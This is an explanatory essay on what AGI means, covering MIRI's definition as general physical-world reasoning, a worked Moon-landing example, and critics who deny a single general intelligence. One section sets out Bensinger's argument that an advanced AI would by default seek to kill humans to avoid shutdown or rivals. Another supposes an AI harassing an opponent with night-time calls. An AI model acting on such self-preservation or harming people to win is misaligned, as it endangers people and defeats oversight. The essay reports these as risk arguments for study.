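# Artificial general intelligence as general reasoning about the physical world, and the objection that general intelligence is not a natural category

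## What people have meant by artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general intelligence, the supposed ability to learn and act well in a very wide range of domains, including ones it was not prepared for. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) noted in *Debates on the Nature of Artificial General Intelligence* that the leading AI developers OpenAI and DeepMind both name AGI in their statements of purpose, and that British and American government documents mention it. Nobody has settled what would count as AGI. Erika Johnson reports that four academics at the University of California San Diego think AGI has already arrived, while other researchers doubt that the term describes anything.

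Some writers on AI risk use "general intelligence" to mean the ability that let humans land on the Moon, which is an ability to reason about physics and engineering that evolution never prepared anyone for. Rob Bensinger calls a machine with the basic version of this ability "STEM-level AGI". Critics reply that there is no single ability of that kind. The vocabulary of this dispute took shape in the 1990s and 2000s, partly in response to a chess computer.

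### Narrow AI

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It won mostly by search. It examined about 200 million positions a second, scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from strong players, and chose the move that led to the best position it could force. Deep Blue could only play chess, and its engineers would have had to write new software to make it play draughts. Researchers call such a system narrow AI, meaning that it is competent only in the task or domain it was built for. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* puts Deep Blue in the same class as AlphaFold, a program that beats human scientists at predicting the shapes of proteins.

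Some of the field's founders expected a champion chess machine to be much more than a chess player. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, recalls that Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Newell and his co-authors did allow that a machine might play chess well by some trick as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg, but they saw no such trick in prospect. Deep Blue later succeeded by roughly that kind of trick.

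Combining narrow systems does not obviously produce general intelligence. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs of the day, so that it is superhuman at a few things, mediocre at some and terrible at most. A person's skills are uneven too, but unlike a person, the Kludge AI might not be able to apply what it has learned in one domain to another, or to handle a problem that none of its component programs covers.

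### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research, in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which expressed worry about arms races. Gubrud argued that people limit how fast a country can arm itself, because they get tired, go home, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight, and that a machine that could replace them would remove this limit. He therefore defined advanced AGI by the work it could take over. It would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needs a human intelligence. His examples include running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. He did not require consciousness, or any competence irrelevant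 to the job.

AI researchers took no notice, according to *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a compilation of definitions. They got the term from a different source. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and could not find a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built a chess player as strong as Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" to mean the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has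 a mind.

According to *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, Goertzel and Legg's definition requires an AGI to be able to learn to solve problems that nobody gave it or told it about when it was built. Of the definition's requirements, this is the one Deep Blue most plainly failed. Goertzel was never quite happy with the word "general", and he admits that no real system will ever be totally general, though some can be more general than others.

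Mitchell sees the new term as an attempt to return the field to its original goal after years of work on single tasks. Joanna Bryson was doing AI research at the time. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, she calls the term "a pejorative" that made everyone outside the AGI camp look frivolous, although much of the "narrow" work on games later helped the whole field.

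### Two questions that sort the definitions

Definitions have multiplied since. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) want to replace the term, but their way of sorting its meanings is useful whether or not one agrees with them. They ask whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or need only be able to learn them, and how wide the range of tasks is. Slightly simplified, the range may cover everything, everything humans do, or only economically valuable work.

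Legg and Marcus Hutter considered the widest range of environments. In 2007 they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they included every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. They called this universal intelligence, and no finite mind has it fully. They measure success, but an agent could hardly succeed in so many unfamiliar environments without learning as it went.

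François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC puzzle tests, defined intelligence in 2019 as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, they get the same score on a test of skill. Chollet's measure rates the first as far more intelligent, provided that its makers did not build the answer in. He treats generality as a spectrum and thinks it unsound to aim at AGI in any absolute sense.

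In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that grades performance separately from generality. A "competent" AGI would match the median skilled adult on most tasks, an "expert" one the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one would outperform everyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), give the Go program AlphaGo as the scale's example of a narrow virtuoso. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks a general system must do. As Scientific American points out, their paper leaves open which tasks to use and how many of them make a system general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the scale with a framework of cognitive abilities for evaluating systems.

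In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". They score this on ten broad, equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of new information. They deliberately exclude economic value because their standard is one educated person, not the combined know-how of an economy.

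The two remaining definitions centre on economic value. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI, proposed in 2005 replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with an "employment test". It would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines could do acceptably. He later decided that the capability to automate a job was enough, whether or not anyone used it, partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. He favoured building "educable" systems that could learn any job, rather than a collection of special-purpose machines. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without mentioning learning.

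| Definition | Do the tasks, or learn them? | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Do, though success on this scale would take learning | Every computable environment |
| Chollet | Learn | A stated scope, with human-like generality as the reference point |
| Morris and colleagues | Do, with learning as one of the tasks | Most cognitive tasks that humans do |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Do, with storing new information as one of the tests | The cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult |
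| Nilsson | Do, preferably by way of learning | Ordinary paid jobs |
| OpenAI | Do | Most economically valuable work |

A model could outperform people in most of today's occupations because its makers trained it on each one, yet be unable to learn a new occupation. It would satisfy OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence but do badly on Chollet's. The difference matters to anyone interested in the Moon landing, because spaceflight was once a job that nobody had done.

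### The disappearance of physical tasks

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would soon be able to grease a car, "read Shakespeare", "play office politics" and "have a fight". Mitchell observes that common definitions have since narrowed. Researchers found it much easier to build a program that wins at chess than a robot that folds laundry or fixes plumbing, and they limited the definition of AGI to "cognitive tasks". In Scientific American she adds that the standard later became what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

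Goertzel and colleagues still included physical skills in 2012, long after the trouble with robots was plain. The "coffee test" they adopted requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and work out how to make coffee. Others leave physical skills out, but not always for the reason Mitchell gives. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues treat physical abilities as adding to a system's generality without being a prerequisite for it. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) find that choice unexplained, since physical tasks seem no harder to specify and test than mental ones. They think it expresses a judgement about which kinds of work matter.

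These definitions dropped physical control, the accurate movement of a body or a machine in real time. They mostly kept physical reasoning, which is working out what will happen in the material world and what to do about it. A machine could be very bad at doing laundry and still work out how much fuel a rocket needs. The tests that Hendrycks and colleagues propose include questions on forces and the shapes of molecules. Gubrud's factory manager did not need hands. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that has no body but can run laboratory equipment and robots through a computer, and might design robots for itself.

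### What makes a category natural

A precise definition can still group together things that have little to do with one another. "Objects in this house that weigh less than a kilogram" is precise, but knowing that something belongs to this group lets us predict almost nothing else about it. Philosophers call a category natural, or a natural kind, when its members share an underlying cause or structure, so that knowing one property lets us predict others.

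Chemical elements are the standard example of a natural category. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev noticed a gap below aluminium in his periodic table and predicted that an unknown element would fill it, with a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. Four years later Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium and first measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure, and a purer one had a density of 5.9. Physicists later explained why such predictions succeed. Every atom of an element has the same number of protons, and that number determines how its electrons are arranged and therefore most of its chemistry.

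For much of the eighteenth century, chemists held that anything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston and gives it off in burning, and that a rusting metal loses it too. The idea explained many observations. But metals get heavier when they turn to rust or ash, which is odd if they are losing something, so a few defenders suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. In the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier showed that the metal takes in a gas from the air, which he named oxygen. The earlier chemists had been right that burning and rusting are related, but wrong about what they have in common.

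A term can also fail by covering two different things. "Jade" refers to two minerals that look alike, so a chemist who assumed that every piece had the same composition would often be wrong. Most critics of general intelligence have something closer to this in mind. They accept that people reason, plan and remember, but doubt that these abilities come from a common source.

Some uses of the term AGI don't depend on whether general intelligence is one thing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a "deflationary" use, as shorthand for results on an agreed set of tasks, with no claim about what produces them. DeepMind's ladder and Nilsson's count of jobs would both work on that basis. But anyone who expects a machine that masters some sciences to master the rest, including fields in which nobody trained it, is relying on a common cause, much as Mendeleev did when he filled a gap in the periodic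 table. The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks there is no such common cause. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American, and she pointed out that abilities can even work against each other: the flexibility that makes young children fast learners also makes them poor long-term planners. Those who define AGI by the Moon landing, by contrast, think that one ability, or a small set of abilities that occur together, took humans from the savannah to orbital mechanics.

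## AGI as general reasoning about the physical world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who have all worked at MIRI, have done the most to set out this definition. Yudkowsky's version came first. Between 2015 and 2017 he wrote most of the AI safety articles in Arbital, an online encyclopedia, and Arbital's *Artificial General Intelligence* begins by comparing humans with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. People also drive cars and do algebra, which their distant ancestors did not do, and natural selection has not had time to adapt the brain to such tasks. Yudkowsky uses "general intelligence" for whatever gives humans this range and chimpanzees much less of it. An AGI would have some form of the same ability and could learn domains "it had no inkling of when it was switched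 on".

Yudkowsky tries to keep theory out of the definition. He points to a fact about humans and other animals and leaves open what in the brain explains it. He guesses that the explanation is a mixture of new mental algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources, and he admits that nobody knows how many factors are involved. The "one ability" in the definition could therefore turn out to be a bundle, but what matters to him is that humans use the same bundle for shipbuilding, algebra and astronomy.

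Bensinger gives a similar account in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), where "ruin" means human extinction or something close to it. By general intelligence he means "whatever it is that lets human brains do astrophysics, category theory, etc." Category theory is a very abstract branch of mathematics, and skill at it did not help our ancestors survive on the savannah. OpenAI had released the language model GPT-4 a month earlier, and Bensinger saw that it might already count as AGI on some definitions. To clearly exclude it, he used the term "STEM-level AGI" (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics).

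Bensinger's *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), written after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for the argument in explicit steps, gives the sharper definition. It defines a STEM-level AGI as a system with "the basic mental machinery" needed to reason about every hard science roughly as well as people do. This machinery is distinct from knowledge, so such a system might be unable to do physics because it had never studied it, as is true of many intelligent people.

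Bensinger writes in a footnote that people, unlike birds and nematode worms, have a kind of problem-solving ability that extends to inventing steam engines and landing on the Moon, although natural selection never favoured anyone for starting an industrial revolution. In another footnote, he concedes that "basic mental machinery" is vague and suggests instead an AI that matches smart humans across all the scientific work that humans do in one hard science. When a critic complained that STEM is a subject and not a level, Bensinger replied that he would also accept "AI that can reason about the physical world in general", but preferred to name the sciences because that made it clearer why GPT-4 fell short.

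Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in 2025, in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can swim miles below the surface. Humans have flown faster and gone deeper in aircraft and submarines that they designed, though they have no instinct for building either, and the hardest engineering problem most of their ancestors faced was making a spear. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should judge how general a mind is by how much it learns rather than how much it knows.

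### Working through a Moon landing

The last stage of a flight to the Moon shows the kind of reasoning the definition is meant to capture, and how much of the work can be done without it. A lander in low lunar orbit travels sideways at more than 1.6 kilometres a second. There is no air to slow it, so the engine has to cancel that speed while also holding the craft up against the Moon's gravity. The two tasks together require a change in velocity of about 2.1 kilometres a second.

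A rocket changes its velocity by throwing mass out behind it. Suppose that a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass dm of exhaust at speed vₑ. By the conservation of momentum, the rocket gains a velocity of vₑ × dm/m. Adding up these gains while the mass falls from m₀ to m₁ gives the rocket equation:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀/m₁)

With an exhaust speed of about 3.05 kilometres a second, m₀/m₁ is e raised to the power 2.1/3.05, which is almost exactly 2. About half of the lander's mass at the start of the descent must therefore be propellant. For a lander of 15 tonnes, roughly the mass of Apollo 11's, that means 7.5 tonnes. Apollo 11's lander carried about 8 tonnes, which left a little for hovering while Neil Armstrong looked for a spot without boulders.

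A narrow program needs no concept of a moon to do this calculation far faster than any person. A better program, which also needs no such concept, could search through thousands of ways to throttle and tilt the engine and find the descent that uses the least fuel.

But somebody has to think of a plan before the calculation can start. In the early 1960s, one leading proposal was to land the whole ship on the Moon and fly it home from there. A rival proposal was to leave the main ship in lunar orbit and send down a small lander, part of which would climb back up to meet it. The climb back to orbit takes about 1.85 kilometres a second, which the rocket equation converts to a mass ratio of about 1.83. With a ratio of 2 for the descent, each tonne that goes down and comes back up requires 2 × 1.83, or roughly 3.7 tonnes, in orbit at the start, not counting engines and tanks. The capsule that carried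 the Apollo crews home weighed about 5.5 tonnes, so leaving it in orbit saved some 15 tonnes of propellant.

The plan required two spacecraft to find each other and dock in orbit around the Moon, where nobody could rescue the crew if they failed. NASA chose it in 1962, four years before anyone had docked two spacecraft. A narrow program could have compared the proposals once people had written both down and estimated the risk of docking. But someone first had to notice that the spacecraft that returned to Earth did not need to land on the Moon.

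Failures that nobody has listed are even harder to predict, because a program that checks a design against known failures finds only the ones on its list. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in an Apollo capsule during a test on the launch pad. Engineers had designed the cabin to hold pure oxygen in flight at about a third of normal air pressure, because a single gas at low pressure allowed lighter walls and simpler equipment. For the ground test, they raised the oxygen to slightly above the outside air pressure. Materials that are fairly safe in ordinary air burn fiercely in those conditions. The hatch opened inwards, so the pressure of the hot gas held it shut. These facts were all known, but they belonged to the chemistry of fire, the choice of materials, door design and test procedure, and NASA did not put them together in time.

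Much of the engineering consisted of making such connections before something went wrong. The lander's designers first gave the crew seats and large windows. Glass is heavy, and by the rocket equation each kilogram in the crew's cabin required more than two and a half kilograms of propellant to go down and come back up. The designers realised that astronauts do not need to sit where they weigh almost nothing. If the crew stood with their faces close to the glass, they could see the landing site through much smaller windows. The designers found this way to save weight by combining facts about propulsion, materials, guidance and the human body, and specialists in any one of those might have missed it.

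Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger think the thing to explain is the ability to make such connections in a field nobody has worked in before. Apollo does not show that one person alone can have this ability, because some 400,000 people worked on the programme and drew on centuries of written science. A rival explanation gives most of the credit to that accumulated culture.

### How one ability could serve many sciences

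Because humans are better than chimpanzees at so many things without having a separate instinct for each, Yudkowsky infers that the tasks, or at least the human ways of doing them, must have some mental work in common. This shared work need not be obvious. An ancient Greek who knew nothing about the brain would have thought that steering a ship and forging metal were unrelated skills, but a neuroscientist might point out that both involve building long plans out of short, practised actions and correcting a movement while making it. Improvements in the parts of the brain that do these two jobs would make a species better at both sailing and smithing. Yudkowsky warns that this example is drastically simplified and is meant only to show what kind of explanation he expects.

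Bensinger proposes a candidate that fits the sciences better, a set of habits for directing attention to the right details. A program can represent a Go board completely, but no reasoner can represent the physical world in full detail. A reasoner must choose how closely to look and which features to ignore, and keep choosing as the problem changes. An engineer calculating the descent can treat the lander as a single point with a mass, but one worried about fire has to think about the netting and Velcro inside the cabin. Someone with only fixed rules about what to ignore would do well at one of these problems and badly at the other. Bensinger argues that these habits must be very general because the problems of science are so varied.

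Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between narrow and general learning with two people who have moved to a new town. Alice separately memorises the turns to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her three routes, but Beth can drive to places she has never visited, avoid rush-hour traffic, or even lay out the streets of another town. Beth's knowledge is more useful because all the routes depend on the layout she has learned. Similarly, conservation of momentum applies to rockets, cannons and colliding billiard balls, so an engineer who understands it does not have to start from scratch with each.

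The more two tasks have in common, the more easily a system that can do one could learn the other. In a deliberately silly dialogue by Yudkowsky, a sceptic proposes to make AI safe by building one that knows how to do good things but not bad things. Yudkowsky replies that this is like asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. The sceptic insists that blue and red cars look quite different, that no "general car-driving intelligence" exists, and that a specialised blue-car driver would be more efficient. But a system that can handle every blue car on every road has already solved the problems that a red car presents. Its makers would have to add something to stop it from driving red cars, and if that addition failed, the system could drive them.

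Yudkowsky also presents an equally silly opposing view, that no machine could play noughts and crosses without an algorithm general enough to do everything humans do. Chess and Go programs disproved much less extreme versions of that view. The serious disagreements lie between these extremes, such as whether an AI could be a superb materials engineer but understand little about people, or make excellent predictions without being close to acting on them. The blue-car dialogue cannot settle these questions, because everyone already knows that driving a red car takes no extra skill. Nobody has a comparable measure of how far designing an alloy is from deceiving a customer. Yudkowsky suspects that people usually underestimate how much tasks overlap, because the differences are easier to see than the shared mental work. He may be right, but as he says himself, arguments about people's psychology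 are no substitute for data about minds.

A general mind could also make plans that pass through several domains. When AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its plans consisted only of legal moves on a Go board. Bensinger describes the hypotheses it could consider as sequences of board positions, whereas a scientist's hypotheses concern states of the physical universe. Yudkowsky points out that a prank telephone call in the middle of the night might have helped AlphaGo win by making Lee tired. AlphaGo could not have thought of this, because it would have needed to learn that its opponent was human, that humans sleep, that they play worse after a bad night, that they wake up to answer telephones, and that some internet services can place calls. If any one of these facts were missing, the others would be useless. The goal in this example is sinister, but the form of reasoning is the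 same as in the decision to make Apollo's astronauts stand up.

### Neither human-level nor perfect

Yudkowsky distinguishes "AGI" from "human-level AI". People often treat the terms as synonyms, which he thinks is an easy mistake to make because humans are the only example of general intelligence anyone has seen. The human brain contains whatever makes it general, along with much that evolution added for other purposes, such as running, throwing stones and outwitting rivals. A machine might have the general part without the rest. It could then be weaker than a person overall but still learn a far wider range of subjects than a chimpanzee can. Yudkowsky imagines that it would not resemble an impaired human, or anything else people have met.

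A machine might pass the human level quickly, or never be at that level in any simple sense. MIRI's *The Problem* expects weak AIs to have a strange mixture of skills, some well below the human range and some above it. Such a system could count as general on Yudkowsky's definition if it could learn new fields, even if its performance in the old ones was uneven.

General intelligence also falls far short of the ability to solve every problem. Humans learn to walk much more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively the simpler task. They write computer programs badly, in part because their brains evolved for tasks such as spotting predators. Some problems are too hard for any mind. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns a string of characters into a short code, and if the function is secure, even a superintelligence that could design spacecraft could not work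 backwards from the code to a long random string. Yet a trivial program can output the string if the person who chose it has copied it into the program.

Yudkowsky rejects the argument from such cases that minds merely solve more or fewer problems, and that the human range is therefore nothing special. The fact that nobody can reverse a secure hash does not explain why people landed on the Moon and chimpanzees did not. He is comparing species, which is also different from asking why some people do better than others on mental tests, a question psychologists discuss in terms of the general factor, g.

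### Degrees of generality, or a single threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares think that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue could play only chess. AlphaGo's successors used a variant of its method to play Go and to break records in chess, and related programs did well at Atari video games, but none of them could drive to a shop to buy milk. Bensinger likewise considers AlphaZero, which learned several board games, more general than AlphaGo. A mouse that learns its way through a maze has some of this generality, and an engineer has much more.

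Thane Ruthenis disagrees, arguing in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. Ruthenis defends Yudkowsky and Soares's well-known pessimism about alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, but warns that the essay does not speak for either of them.

Ruthenis begins with analogies to Turing-completeness and probability theory. A computing system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. A set of rules that falls just short of this can solve only a smaller class of problems, even though the missing feature may be quite simple. So at least one important capability is all-or-nothing. In probability theory, a few reasonable demands on how to reason from incomplete information determine the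 rules, and anyone who departs from those rules runs into problems. So there may sometimes be only one correct way to do something.

Ruthenis argues that human thought is universal in a similar sense. People can model any mathematical object, using pen and paper if it is too big to hold in mind. They also replace complicated systems with simpler ones, treating a long series of chess moves as a strategy or a crowd of traders as a market. The simpler system follows its own rules, just as a ball behaves differently from the particles inside it. A mind in a world much larger than itself has to simplify in this way, and it can never know in advance what sort of object it will meet at the next level of abstraction. On this argument, it needs to be able to model anything, and having only part of that ability would be no use.

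The weak point is the step from Turing-completeness to intelligence. A home computer is Turing-complete apart from its limited memory, but that doesn't enable it to work out how to land on the Moon. In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis answered a similar objection by saying that general intelligence is a planning algorithm that needs Turing-completeness to work, and is therefore all-or-nothing too. But something can depend on an all-or-nothing ingredient and still vary by degrees. A car either has an engine or does not, but cars with engines vary in speed. Ruthenis would need to show that the planning algorithm itself cannot exist in partial forms, and the analogies do not show that.

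The essay concedes that a mind might have the general mechanism but give it little computing power, use it rarely, or let instinct override it. Humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains had reached the modern size. So the mechanism could appear suddenly while outward ability grew slowly, which brings the two views closer together. They still disagree in practice about whether developers can learn from weaker systems. If generality increases by degrees, developers can study those systems and apply the lessons to stronger ones. Ruthenis expects those lessons to fail, because in a weak AGI the older, specialised machinery would still be producing nearly all of the behaviour.

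This also makes the claim hard to test. In Ruthenis's example, a language model is told that a nonsense word, "vulpnftj", equals −1 and is asked to add 3 to it. The model answers 2. Ruthenis thinks the model has only put a new name into a ready-made template for variables, although this looks like learning. Higher templates would cover whole kinds of equation, and still higher ones would cover mathematical reasoning or philosophy. A model with enough templates could respond sensibly to almost anything without being able to create a new template. Ruthenis accepts that its answers might then be indistinguishable from those of a system with the general mechanism, and would look for the mechanism inside the system with better tools for inspecting neural networks.

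Bensinger has suggested a different kind of threshold, the ability to eventually build a superintelligence. He thinks a million chimpanzees would fail even with billions of years, unless selection changed their brains in the meantime, while the best human scientists would eventually succeed. Such a threshold can exist even if generality comes in degrees, just as a rocket's speed rises smoothly but the rocket escapes from the Earth only if it goes fast enough.

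### Why Bensinger connects this ability with danger

Bensinger chose the hard sciences as his standard because science produces technology, and humans dominate other animals mainly through technology. MIRI's essay argues that having all the sciences at once is worth much more than the sum of their separate contributions. An insight in one field opens up problems in another, and sometimes creates a new field.

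He also expects a machine with this ability to overtake human scientists almost as soon as it reaches their level. One of his reasons is the history of Go, where programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to being unbeatable by the strongest within a year, according to a passage he quotes from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He adds that the example is not representative. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of Go strategy and surpassed every human player in three days.

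Bensinger's other reasons are advantages that machines could have over the human brain. People can barely multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, while a machine might hold thousands of mathematical structures in working memory at once. Natural selection never tuned the brain for science, but engineers can tune a machine for it. Software also runs faster on more hardware. Developers use far more computing power to train a system than to run one copy of it, so whoever had trained a STEM-level AGI could probably run many copies. Bensinger thinks any one of several such advantages could be enough to take AI well beyond the human level, and that AI would stay near that level for decades only if all of them failed.

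The evidence from Go is weaker than it looks, because a program can play millions of games against itself in a few days, with the rules settling who won, while a rocket designer cannot test millions of rockets. Several people who replied to Bensinger made this objection, arguing that new technology takes many rounds of experiment and that beyond some point extra thinking adds little. Another reader answered that humans had taken over most of the planet in a few thousand years, without waiting for evolution to equip them, so better thinking can evidently speed things up a great deal. Both points seem right. The comparison with the brain gives good reason to expect a machine scientist to think faster than people do, but how soon it could turn its ideas into working devices depends on how much it would have to build and test.

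Bensinger's structured argument then runs as follows, with STEM-level AGI in nearly every step:

1. By default, a STEM-level AGI that understands its situation and does not value human survival for its own sake will want to kill all humans if it can. Humans use resources, and they might shut it down or build a rival.
2. By default, STEM-level AGIs will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. By default, developers will soon make early STEM-level AGIs capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
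4. If nobody makes a breakthrough in alignment or in global coordination before the first such system, these three facts make human extinction very likely.
5. Very probably, nobody will make such a breakthrough in time.

By "early", Bensinger means within five years of a developer correctly recognising that it could build such a system within a year. He presents the list as a way to organise the discussion, and says people's real reasons for expecting ruin are more varied and less tidy.

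The definition matters most to the third step. A system that can reason about the physical world in general could presumably reason about weapons, factories and its own operators. If its skills were separate, developers might build a system that excelled at chemistry but knew nothing about computer security or human motives, and the blue-car dialogue would be a poor guide. The first two steps are about goals, and would need their own defence even if everyone agreed that general intelligence existed. Yudkowsky similarly argues that someone could doubt that the brain has any deep general algorithm and still expect AI to surpass humanity, because machines run faster and share information more easily.

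Bensinger names two tasks that he expects people to automate only after building STEM-level AGI, if they ever do. One is open-heart surgery with a high success rate in an ordinary, messy operating theatre. The other is all the scientific work in one hard science, at the level of a smart human. He suspects that a narrow system could in principle do either task without the machinery for reasoning about all the other sciences, but he thinks engineers will arrive at the general method first, as natural selection did.

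Bensinger links these tasks to general intelligence through a forecast of the order in which people will invent things. AI systems' later performance in surgery and science is evidence about that forecast. If it is wrong, an AI could meet one of his two definitions but not the other. For example, an AI that matched good chemists across all of chemistry but could not learn geology would be STEM-level according to his footnote but not his main text. Bensinger expects this not to happen, but part of the critics' case is that it could, so the substitute definition cannot settle their dispute.

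### What the definition leaves unmeasured

None of these writers claims to have a formal definition. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mind is more general if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but they admit they have no way to count environments or grade the challenges in them. They would like humanity to have a proper theory before it builds the machines. Bensinger adds that anyone who deeply understood how to reason about the physical world could presumably do much more with AI than people now can.

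When a reader pressed him for details, Bensinger said he was not sure which humans an AI should have to match, and suggested perhaps the top 5 per cent of Americans with doctorates in STEM subjects. He did not know what the "basic mental machinery" consists of, and his view that GPT-4 lacked some of it was a general impression from comparing its output with that of top scientists. He also found it hard to separate having the machinery from being able to grow it, since the mathematician John von Neumann presumably lacked some of it as a small child and his brain developed it as he grew up.

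Bensinger also wanted the definition to include running experiments and using physical tools. This broader definition goes against the trend Mitchell described in Scientific American, in which AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer. It also mixes physical reasoning with physical control. A machine might plan a heart operation perfectly but fail because its robot arm was clumsy. Someone who saw only the result could mistake the arm's clumsiness for a lack of general intelligence.

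MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* defends working without a precise definition of intelligence. It treats intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to achieve goals across many domains, divided by the resources used. A system that gets the same results as another with a tenth of the computing power is therefore more intelligent. The article concedes that this is still vague, but argues that engineers made good progress on self-driving cars without agreeing on what counted as one. A car that crossed the United States in 1995 while steering itself for 98.2 per cent of the way was clearly an advance, even without an agreed definition.

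The comparison with self-driving cars only partly supports MIRI's position. Engineers could do without a definition of the self-driving car because they could count accidents and the miles a car drove without help. Nobody has a comparable measure of progress toward general intelligence. The article acknowledges in a note that AI researchers have plenty of precise measures, but that it is hard to tell how much an improvement on any of them contributes to the final goal.

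Measuring how much a system learns presents the same difficulty. Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, including a great deal about rockets, so a correct answer about a lunar descent may show only that the answer was in the training data. Chollet's definition allows for prior knowledge and practice, but evaluators still have to find out how much of each a system has had. An original contribution to a science would be better evidence because it could not have been in the training data, which is one advantage of Bensinger's insistence on real scientific work.

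## The case that there is no single general intelligence

Critics of the idea of general intelligence make two arguments. Some say that humans, the standard example of a general mind, are specialists who notice only the problems they can solve. Others say that intelligence consists of many abilities with no correct way to add them together, so nobody can say which of two very different minds is more intelligent. A person could accept one argument and reject the other, because a specialist species might still have a place on a single scale of intelligence, and a very versatile one might not.

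### Humans as specialists

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was far easier to make a computer play draughts at an adult level than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This is known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that our ancestors had been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain does both well and without conscious effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because people are bad at it. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, conclude that a task feels easy to people when it mattered to their ancestors' survival, and that this feeling is a poor guide to how hard the task really is.

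Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time. They argue that he isn't actually good at chess, since programs play far better and are no longer difficult to write. He is good compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. LeCun makes the same point in an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), remarking that a 30-dollar gadget can beat most people.

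People usually defend human generality by pointing out either that any educated adult can plan, move around, recognise objects and think abstractly, or that humans can train for almost any occupation, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues think both defences are circular, because they choose their tasks from the things humans do. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2025) explains why the circularity is hard to notice. People have arranged the world so that they mostly face problems they can handle, a process he calls civilisation, and so they struggle to think of mental tasks that are beyond them. He describes human abilities as "a motley bunch", uneven even compared with those of a raven, a cuttlefish or a Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s.

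Togelius is right that a list of human occupations is a biased sample of possible tasks. But the chess example confuses how well people do something with how many things they can do. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least in the time a game allows. Natural selection did not prepare people for chess, yet they can learn it, and even a mediocre result in an unfamiliar field is evidence that their abilities are broad.

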